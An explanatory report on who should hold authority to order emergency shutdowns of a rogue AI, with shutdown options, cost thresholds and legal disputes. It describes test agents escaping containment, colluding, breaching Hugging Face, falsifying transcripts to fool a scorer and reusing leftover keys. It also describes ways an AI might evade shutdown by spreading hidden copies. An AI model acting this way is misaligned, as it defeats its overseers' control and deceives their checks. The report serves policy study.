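# Who should hold authority to order drastic emergency measures against a rogue AI

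## What a rogue AI emergency would ask of the people in charge

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developer and operator did not intend and acts outside their control. If one appeared, somebody would have to decide whether to stop it and how far to go, from ending a single test to switching off data centres, networks or part of a power grid. The largest case so far was in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into another company's computers.

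### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent (a model that can run programs and use tools over many steps with little supervision) a flaw to exploit inside a closed environment. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, on 8 July agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

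Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI going through the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were trying to trick the program that scored their work, and METR's team concluded that they went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program operated. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) had said that the agents were looking for the test's answers.

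Hugging Face noticed the attack first, when its monitoring software flagged the intrusion. Its staff closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had run the whole attack, but the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert went off inside OpenAI's research network, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. That day, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and a week after the attack had ended, the two companies compared their findings and realised that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

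Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems but could not switch them off. The models ran at OpenAI, which could have switched them off but did not know it needed to.

The dates of OpenAI's response come largely from the company itself. The terms of reference that METR and OpenAI agreed on beforehand left out the response process. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that, except where its text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

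### Rogue AI, loss of control and the right to decide

For those days in July, the agents fit the definition of rogue AI, because nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face and nobody at OpenAI was directing them. But the incident was not a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses that term only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Ordinary security work was enough to evict the agents from Hugging Face.

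The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models defines loss of control differently. Its definition, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, covers risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, regardless of how difficult it would be to regain control. An official using this definition might count the events of July 2026 as loss of control, while one using the international report's definition would not. A law that granted emergency powers in response to "loss of control" would therefore have to specify which definition applied.

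Opinions vary greatly on how likely the graver situation is. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the relevant capabilities in AI systems, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. That assessment predates the July incident.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts possible responses into three classes by severity. The mildest class covers closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The second covers shutting down networks and cutting off compute, meaning the chips and data centres on which AI systems run. The most severe extends to power and other critical infrastructure, where catastrophic side effects are accepted to prevent something worse. Everything Hugging Face and OpenAI did in July belongs in the mildest class. No country has yet faced a case that called for shutting down a power grid or the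 internet, so any account of how such an order would go is extrapolated from smaller AI incidents and other kinds of emergency.

A decision right is the recognised power to give a particular order, as distinct from advising on it or carrying it out. As one of its remedies, OpenAI has promised to "clarify decision rights" for incidents of this kind, including the power to pause or end an activity, isolate systems and approve their return to service. The promise suggests that those rights were less clear in July than they should have been.

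### From warning to restart

An order to stop an AI system comes in the middle of a longer process. First, a person or a monitoring tool raises a warning. Specialists assess what is happening and how sure they are, then advise whoever has the authority to decide. That person gives the order or declines to. If given, the order must reach the people or machines able to act on it, and they must carry it out. Reviewers then establish whether the order was right, and finally the system is restarted if that is safe.

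Published versions are shorter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists four steps (detect, understand, decide, intervene) and notes that they may overlap, since a precautionary stop need not wait for a full explanation. The longer version separates the adviser from the person who gives the order, and the order from its execution, because things can go wrong in the handover.

On 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face began, a monitoring tool at OpenAI picked up suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a shared software service as a message board. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

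On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked the same service offline, a second investigation found that they had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI shut down the service, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet by another route. The weak points in the response were how information was passed up to leaders and the decision to restart the tests.

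Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums this up as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says, more mildly, that some early signals could in hindsight have triggered an earlier response. Although hindsight makes signals look clearer than they were, it is a weak defence of the June decision because the responders had already found both the agents and the message board.

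OpenAI was slow to act even after it took the danger seriously. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys and passwords, and took control of more machines. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

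A restart is also dangerous. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting containment before removing the threat returns everyone to the original emergency, since a hostile system might have left dormant copies of itself. A less serious version of this happened at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

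### False alarms and missed emergencies

Whoever has the authority to order a shutdown can raise a false alarm by ordering one that is not needed, or miss an emergency by failing to order one that is. Both errors are possible even with a device as simple as an escalator's stop button. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell and became trapped on an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. But anyone can also press the button without cause, and the sudden halt can injure people standing on the steps.

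Whether a missed emergency or a false alarm is worse depends on what is being stopped. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026), on AI in time-critical industrial systems, rates missed events as more dangerous than false alarms, but adds that false alarms erode trust over time. False alarms can therefore lead to missed events, because people who have sat through several needless shutdowns will be slower to order the next one.

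A little arithmetic shows why the ranking cannot be universal. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, *F* the cost of a shutdown that nobody needed, and *M* the extra loss from failing to order one that was needed. On expected cost alone, ordering the shutdown is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose that pausing a test needlessly does 1 unit of harm and missing a real escape does 99. The pause is then justified if the probability of an escape is above 1 per cent. If a needless blackout would do as much harm as a missed emergency, the probability of an emergency must be above 50 per cent to justify the blackout. These figures are invented, and in a real crisis nobody would know *p* or *M* precisely, but they show how evidence that easily justifies stopping an experiment can be far too weak to justify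 cutting off a city's electricity.

OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts is to stop when in doubt. If the staff on call cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity, and it is building a way to end runs automatically if nobody responds. That seems right for a test run, where a needless pause wastes some research time. The same rule would be reckless for power supplies, because medical equipment and much else depend on them.

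Time pressure makes both needless shutdowns and missed emergencies more likely. For the same evidence, demanding less proof means missing fewer emergencies but ordering more needless shutdowns. Only better evidence reduces both errors, and gathering it takes time. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to interpret. Its staff first tried commercial models, but the safeguards blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then used other AI tools to do in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. After six days on site, with about $400,000 of free computing credit, METR's team called its answers preliminary.

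The agents moved faster than that, going from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* points out that people under stress also judge worse, and may trust an AI recommendation too readily or override a correct one. Even a correct order can come too late, because stopping the source does not undo harm that has already spread to other systems.

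### Three questions behind the "kill switch"

Much of the public discussion uses the phrase "kill switch", as does the title of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026. The phrase suggests a single device used at a single moment, which makes it easy to confuse three questions: whether a system can be stopped, who may stop it, and what evidence they need. Perez counts four, because he separates the question of whose knowledge should count from that of what evidence is enough.

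The practical means to stop an AI system and the authority to do so don't always go together. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 per cent of these, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, the obstacle for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, because somebody had the practical means to intervene but no clear authority to use them. For physical harms and for agents, the technical means were mostly missing. Machine coding of reported incidents gives rough proportions at best, but the contrast suggests that a law or a device alone may not be enough.

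Two events of mid-2026 illustrate the difference. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Stopping the models worked, but the evidence and authority for the order were in dispute. The government pointed to a method of getting round the models' safeguards, and Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known. In the Hugging Face attack there was little doubt about the harm or about the victim's right to defend itself, but the company that could stop the attack had not noticed it.

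Evidence about AI agents can be hard to trust because the agents may tamper with it. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. All the cases METR found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. METR could not rule out that it had missed more elaborate cases.

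There is no single off switch for AI. Companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful systems run across many, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats shutdown as technically fairly simple if the system is confined to data centres. That was the case for OpenAI in July 2026, and it could end the runs once it knew what was happening. If a model had copied itself to computers elsewhere, responders would have had to find those computers before even an official with full authority could know where to send a shutdown order.

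## What could be shut down, how fast, and at what cost

An order to stop a rogue AI could apply to one agent, the building it runs in, the networks around it or the electricity supply of a whole region. The measures become less precise and more harmful in roughly that order, and different people carry them out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, sets out the American options as six escalating steps, from monitoring by the developer to disconnection from the electricity grid.

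*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of a given switch, who may not be the developer. Before giving an order, an official would need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure.

### One model or agent

The lightest measures act on software. A developer can throttle a model (limit how much it does), stop particular agents or withdraw the model from everyone. Businesses that use agents can do some of this themselves. Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account. According to Axios, it blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says this works even if the agent tries to evade it, but Colgan and colleagues point out that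 an agent may hold credentials no human knows about. The leftover keys that agents reused at OpenAI on 19 July posed the same problem.

Withdrawing a model is technically quick when the developer runs it on its own machines, but people take longer to act, as OpenAI's delay on 19 July showed. The developer can easily turn the model back on later, and most of the harm falls on users. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world, and advises organisations to plan for one. A shutdown could also hamper the emergency response if responders rely on AI tools, as Hugging Face's staff did to make sense of the July attack.

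Withdrawal fails if copies run on machines that the developer does not control. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), adapts the model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer has no way to stop the agent, so any shutdown would have to target the hardware or the network.

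### A data centre or cloud region

A data centre's operator can switch off or disconnect particular machines. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND: "You literally unplug a cable." This should take minutes once a willing person is at the right machine. But the operator might be unwilling or impossible to reach, and Colgan and colleagues note that getting a court order would take time.

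Shutting down a whole building would also cut off everyone else who rents machines there. Shutting down a cloud region, a group of data centres that a provider runs as a unit, could affect shops, hospitals and public offices that have nothing to do with the AI. The operator can switch the machines back on afterwards. Gruetzemacher recommends running them in a diagnostic "safe mode" until responders have confirmed that the threat is gone.

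Data centres also use so much electricity that stopping them suddenly can disturb the grid. In 2026, a power line failed near Washington and data centres switched to backup supplies all at once. This cut demand on PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, by 3 gigawatts in seconds (Savalia, 2026, *3 GW Off PJM, Again*). Lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago, and the grid took 11 minutes to settle (ZURB, *the grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*). Owens (2026) argues in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* that reliability rules have not caught up with this behaviour. An emergency order covering many sites could cause the same disturbance, so the grid operator would need advance warning and the sites should ideally stop in stages.

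Another option is to build the stop into the chips. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley suggested to Hall that each chip could require a message from the authorities every minute to keep running. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar operating licence for chips in 2024. In principle this would be fast and precise. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but need to be made harder to circumvent. However, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* assessed chip features for enforcing rules in 2025 as lacking even working prototypes. Chips already in use without the feature would keep running, and a fault in the signal could stop every healthy system that depended on it.

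### Networks

Segmenting a network means dividing it so that machines in one part cannot reach machines in another. This can be as narrow as blocking a single internet address or as broad as cutting the links between many networks, which also disrupts every other service that uses those links.

Segmentation would require the companies that carry internet traffic, internet exchanges (the buildings where networks connect to one another) and data centre operators to cut connections. One missed connection could leave the AI a way out, so the time needed depends on how quickly officials can reach all of them. Reconnecting is comparatively easy. But a disconnected AI can keep running, so segmentation gives people time to find the machines and switch them off.

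### Electricity

Cutting a data centre's grid supply would probably hurt its neighbours before it affected the AI. Utilities and grid operators would make the cut, but large data centres have backup power for when the grid supply fails. Data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, used backup power for several days after a substation fire in the summer of 2025 (Gottlieb, *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*). In July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators during a heatwave so that residents could run air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). *Power First* (Vincent, 2026) describes a trend among AI developers towards using on-site generation as a permanent supply rather than a backup, which will make grid cuts less effective as it spreads.

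Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut a weak backstop at best and conclude that US officials could not lawfully make one quickly. An effective order would also have to cover the generators, and anyone who can get to the generators can probably get to the servers. Cutting the power makes most sense in something like the rented data centre described above, where the location is known and everyone who could have stopped the software has failed to. The white paper adds that a capable AI could cause these failures by deceiving or coercing the people responsible.

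Blacking out a whole region would be far worse. Gruetzemacher expects the most severe shutdowns to disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Engineers could restore the power, but restarting a grid that has gone completely dark takes much longer than switching it off, and people would die in the meantime.

### Vermeer's three global options

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what options would remain if an AI had spread around the world, or was about to, and posed an imminent catastrophic danger. He examines three measures with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice: shutting down the internet, detonating nuclear weapons in space to produce an electromagnetic pulse, and releasing other AI programs against the rogue one. He leaves out cutting power to data centres and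 segmenting networks because they are more local, so his pessimism about the three global measures does not extend to them.

One of three ways to attack the internet uses the Border Gateway Protocol, the system through which networks announce which addresses they can reach. If all the largest carriers withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of those carriers are outside the United States, and monitoring systems would probably detect the change and start to reverse it automatically.

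Another method targets the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Vermeer thinks this may be the easier approach, but other computers store copies of the root records, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, so losing the system might harm the people trying to stop the AI more than the AI itself.

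The last method is to physically disconnect the internet. There are more than 1,000 internet exchanges and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some. Disconnecting every exchange would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet. Changes to software and settings could be reversed within days, but damaged exchanges and cables would need repairs.

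A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse would do more lasting damage. The explosion sends out a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. Strong effects cover a surprisingly small area, of about 100,000 square kilometres per warhead. Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

(0.1 × 150,000,000) / 100,000 = 150 detonations.

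The detonations would have to be staggered, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover between them. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the electromagnetic field inside about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulse could therefore wreck the power grid but leave many of the AI's servers intact. Nobody can find out how well it would work without an actual detonation.

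Vermeer lists four conditions for using an electromagnetic pulse. It must damage electronics enough, enough suitable weapons must be available, the pulse must harm the AI more than humanity's ability to respond, and it must not provoke nuclear retaliation. He thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, particularly for a global attack. If the targets are known, cutting their power is better.

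The third option is to fight AI with AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the pulse or the internet shutdown, but they are speculative. A hunter/killer AI might lose if it were strictly limited, but giving it enough freedom to win might let it escape control too. Its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. It would lose that advantage if officials had already shut the data centres down, so the order of the measures would matter.

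Vermeer's study is a preliminary desk analysis, and its negative conclusions depend partly on requiring one country to act alone and quickly. Planning with other governments beforehand could make other responses possible. In September 2026, Vermeer told Hall that local measures could be enough for the kinds of incident seen so far.

### Matching the measure to the danger

Gruetzemacher, who peer reviewed Vermeer's study, offers a way to choose between these measures. He uses three severity classes, numbered from 0 (the mildest) to 2, and Class 0 ends at the disruption of a single data centre. He also names five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate globally, ordered roughly from the least to the most collateral damage that shutting them down would cause: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. He expects a large jump after the first data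 centre, because an AI that has spread beyond one site has probably spread to many.

The right response also depends on whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it. If it is, Gruetzemacher recommends escalating measures. Each step needs more senior authorisation than the last and stays in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. An accidental loss of control might come from many AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene, as in a stock market flash crash. For this he recommends circuit breakers, which cut the connections automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have them. He generally advises against circuit breakers for Class 2 shutdowns, where a false alarm would be catastrophic.

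The two situations may be hard to tell apart during an emergency. The agents at OpenAI deliberately broke through security controls, which looks adversarial, but their cooperation grew out of a message board that nobody had planned. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that responders would need to recognise the difference and that his framework does not cover detection. He also requires extremely high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown, but concedes that responders may be unable to reach it quickly.

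His threshold for each class is that the incident should threaten about as much damage as the response would cause. The calculation from the previous section shows why this can only be a minimum. Let *C* be the harm that a measure does, *D* the damage it prevents if it works, and *q* the chance that it works, with *p* again the chance of a real emergency. On expected cost alone, the measure is worth ordering when *pqD* is greater than *C*, or

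*p* > *C* / (*qD*).

If the incident would do only as much harm as the measure (*D* = *C*), even a measure that always works is not worth ordering, because at best it does as much harm as it prevents. If the incident would do ten times as much harm, a measure that always works is justified when the chance of a real emergency is above 10 per cent. If the measure works only one time in five, that chance must be above 50 per cent. Vermeer's global options would do great harm and are unlikely to work, so they could be justified only if the danger were enormous and the evidence for it strong.

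### Known data centres and scattered copies

Almost every measure described so far acts on a particular place, so a rogue AI is easy to stop in a few known data centres and hard to stop once copies have spread. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests tracing the AI through its internet addresses, but warns that this could be effectively impossible if copies are running on personal computers or a botnet (a network of hijacked machines). The remaining options would be shutting down parts of the grid or using electromagnetic weapons or pervasive cyber weapons, and it is unclear whether even these would work.

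Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less compute than training it. A copy could therefore run in places that are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could have trained it. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has become independent but has not yet set up spare copies. During that period, it is vulnerable because it depends on identifiable machines.

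After that, a shutdown could appear to succeed and still fail. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights across thousands of consumer devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news and reassemble the AI when governments start relaxing their restrictions. He accepts that an AI running this way would be very slow, and nobody has seen one do it. But the example shows why responders could not treat inactivity as proof that a shutdown had worked.

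Waiting gives officials better evidence, but it can also raise the amount of evidence they need to justify a shutdown, which is a strong argument for acting early. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rogue AI would do 100 units of harm if it weren't stopped. Trying to stop it inside one data centre does 1 unit of harm and works nine times in ten, so the order is justified if the chance of a real emergency is above about 1 per cent. Once the AI has spread, the only option left might be a network shutdown that does 15 units of harm and works one time in five. That order would be justified only if the chance of a real emergency were above 75 per cent.

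The case for acting quickly applies mainly to small measures. Early orders rest on thin evidence and will often respond to false alarms, and a needless blackout does as much harm on the first day of an emergency as on the tenth.

Governments could also make the machines easier to find. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres as technically ready now, and recommends starting soon because the task becomes harder as more chips are sold. Stricter identity checks by cloud companies and online financial services could slow an AI trying to rent machines or earn money.

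### Effects in other countries

Even the mildest measures can affect people abroad. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026, after a US order, affected users everywhere. Cutting a major internet exchange or cable would disconnect people whose governments had no part in the decision. An attack on the root servers, which are run by organisations in Sweden, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, would affect almost every country that uses the internet.

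A country acting alone may also achieve little. The UK government rejected calls for an AI "kill switch" in September 2026. Hale (2026) reported the decision in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, under a headline warning that American systems would overwhelm Britain anyway. The United States has more of the relevant companies and infrastructure, but Colgan and colleagues note that an AI could move to computers outside US jurisdiction. Gruetzemacher argues that once an AI had become established across borders, no country could manage it without cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

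An electromagnetic pulse would be the most dangerous measure to use without warning. Vermeer says it would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack, and that even US partners with nuclear weapons might retaliate. Every nuclear-armed state would need to know about it beforehand and believe the explanation. The governments to warn before an internet shutdown would include those that host the root server operators and those at the other end of any affected cable. Neighbouring grid operators would need warning of a large power cut.

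Those warnings take time, and officials could not safely send them over networks that the AI might be reading or that they were about to shut down. Before an emergency, governments would need to agree on separate channels and a way to authenticate messages.

### Which measures can be undone

The table lists the measures roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. The times are rough estimates, since nobody has tried most of these measures against an AI.

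| Measure | Who physically acts | Time to take effect | Undoing it | Harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling or withdrawing a model | Developer | Minutes to hours | Easy | Users lose a service |
| Cutting off a data centre or cloud region | Data centre operator | Minutes once a willing person is there | Usually easy | Other customers lose service; the grid may be disturbed |
| Segmenting networks | Carriers, exchanges and data centre operators | Hours or longer | Fairly easy | Every service on the severed links fails |
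| Cutting grid power | Utilities and grid operators | At once for neighbours, possibly days for data centres | Hours to days or longer | Severe, including deaths if the area is large |
| Shutting down the internet | Carriers, root server operators and exchange staff worldwide | About a day through the name system; longer by hand | Days if only settings change, much longer after physical damage | Severe and global |
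| Electromagnetic pulse | Armed forces | Seconds per detonation, but many would have to be staggered | Impossible for the equipment it destroys | Catastrophic, with a risk of nuclear war |

Cancelling an emergency order does not always undo its effects. A developer can restore a model in minutes, but a hospital that depended on it may already have harmed a patient. Destroying a single rack of servers, by contrast, is permanent but may hurt nobody except its owner. A shutdown also does more harm the longer it lasts, and an adversarial AI might force responders to keep one in place for weeks while they searched for copies.

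These differences are a reason to put different people in charge of different measures. A person on duty can reasonably pause a test, because a mistake does little harm and somebody else can correct it the next morning. Nobody could correct a mistaken pulse, and a mistaken blackout could kill people before anyone realised the error. Gruetzemacher also proposes building up food supplies and spare power capacity so that leaders would be more willing to order a severe shutdown if necessary. These reserves would reduce the harm from a false alarm, but could make leaders quicker to raise one.

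The people best placed to use the small measures, however, may not want to. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because they would lose money and an advantage over competitors by stopping a system. If the AI escapes, much of the damage falls on other people.

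## Who can give such an order today

A developer can stop a model on its own machines without anyone's permission. If the developer refuses, or does not know that it should, someone else needs the power to make the developer stop it. No US federal statute gives an official that power. The government came close to exercising such a power on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic and the company switched off two models worldwide.

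### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

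Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 and found what it considered a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

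Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An unnamed source at Anthropic said that the government phoned at 1 pm, before any written order existed, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without offering details. The models were still running when that deadline passed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm, nearly three hours after the deadline. Users lost access by about 10 pm.

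The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any country or to give any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. The order as reported did not require Anthropic to switch the models off, but the company blocked everyone's access because it could not check users' nationality in real time and the ban covered its own foreign employees.

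### Whether using a model is an export

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

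Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

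The main weakness is that users receive only a model's answers, while the model itself stays on the company's servers. The department concluded in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

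Export rules treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary users of Fable receive neither. The government could answer that a rival might "distil" the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers. The essay replies that engineers can similarly sometimes work backwards from an ordinary program to its source code, yet the rules expressly exclude finished programs from this kind of export.

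The order also does not match the regulation, because the regulation concerns particular countries and the order covered Canadians and Britons as fully as Russians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for a worldwide ban on that ground.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) makes the best case for the order. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks. A model's answers could therefore count as controlled technology. If Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers, the government might justify cutting off all foreign access as a precaution. Rozenshtein calls the authority plausible and the facts murky. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research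 group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

No court decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge on 23 June to cancel the order, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. It dropped the case after access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

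### The dispute over the evidence

The administration could begin its case with Anthropic's own warnings. The company had repeatedly called Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release, so Fable 5 was safe to sell only if its safeguards held. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote in a post that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to bypass those safeguards to get a cyberweapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration acted reluctantly (detailed in Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export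 controls on Anthropic*).

Accused of singling out one company, officials told Axios that no other model had reached the bar set by Mythos. They already distrusted Anthropic's handling of access. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation it linked to the Chinese Communist Party could use Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the organisation's access without needing a threat.

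Anthropic replied that the supposed jailbreak was routine security work. According to CEPA, a think tank, Amazon's researchers took open-source code with known weaknesses, added new code with deliberate flaws, and asked the models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when the researchers then asked it to fix the code. Anthropic said that the flaws were minor, that other public models could find them, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. A source close to the company added that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that the government had not objected.

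Anthropic later tested that comparison. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack on one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Nearly 80 cybersecurity specialists asked the government to lift the order. Their open letter, quoted in Fortune (2026), pointed out that AI had been finding bugs and writing working attacks at superhuman levels since the previous year.

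The public evidence favours Anthropic's position on whether this technique unlocked anything special. Much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, but the government has published no technical findings to counter it. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

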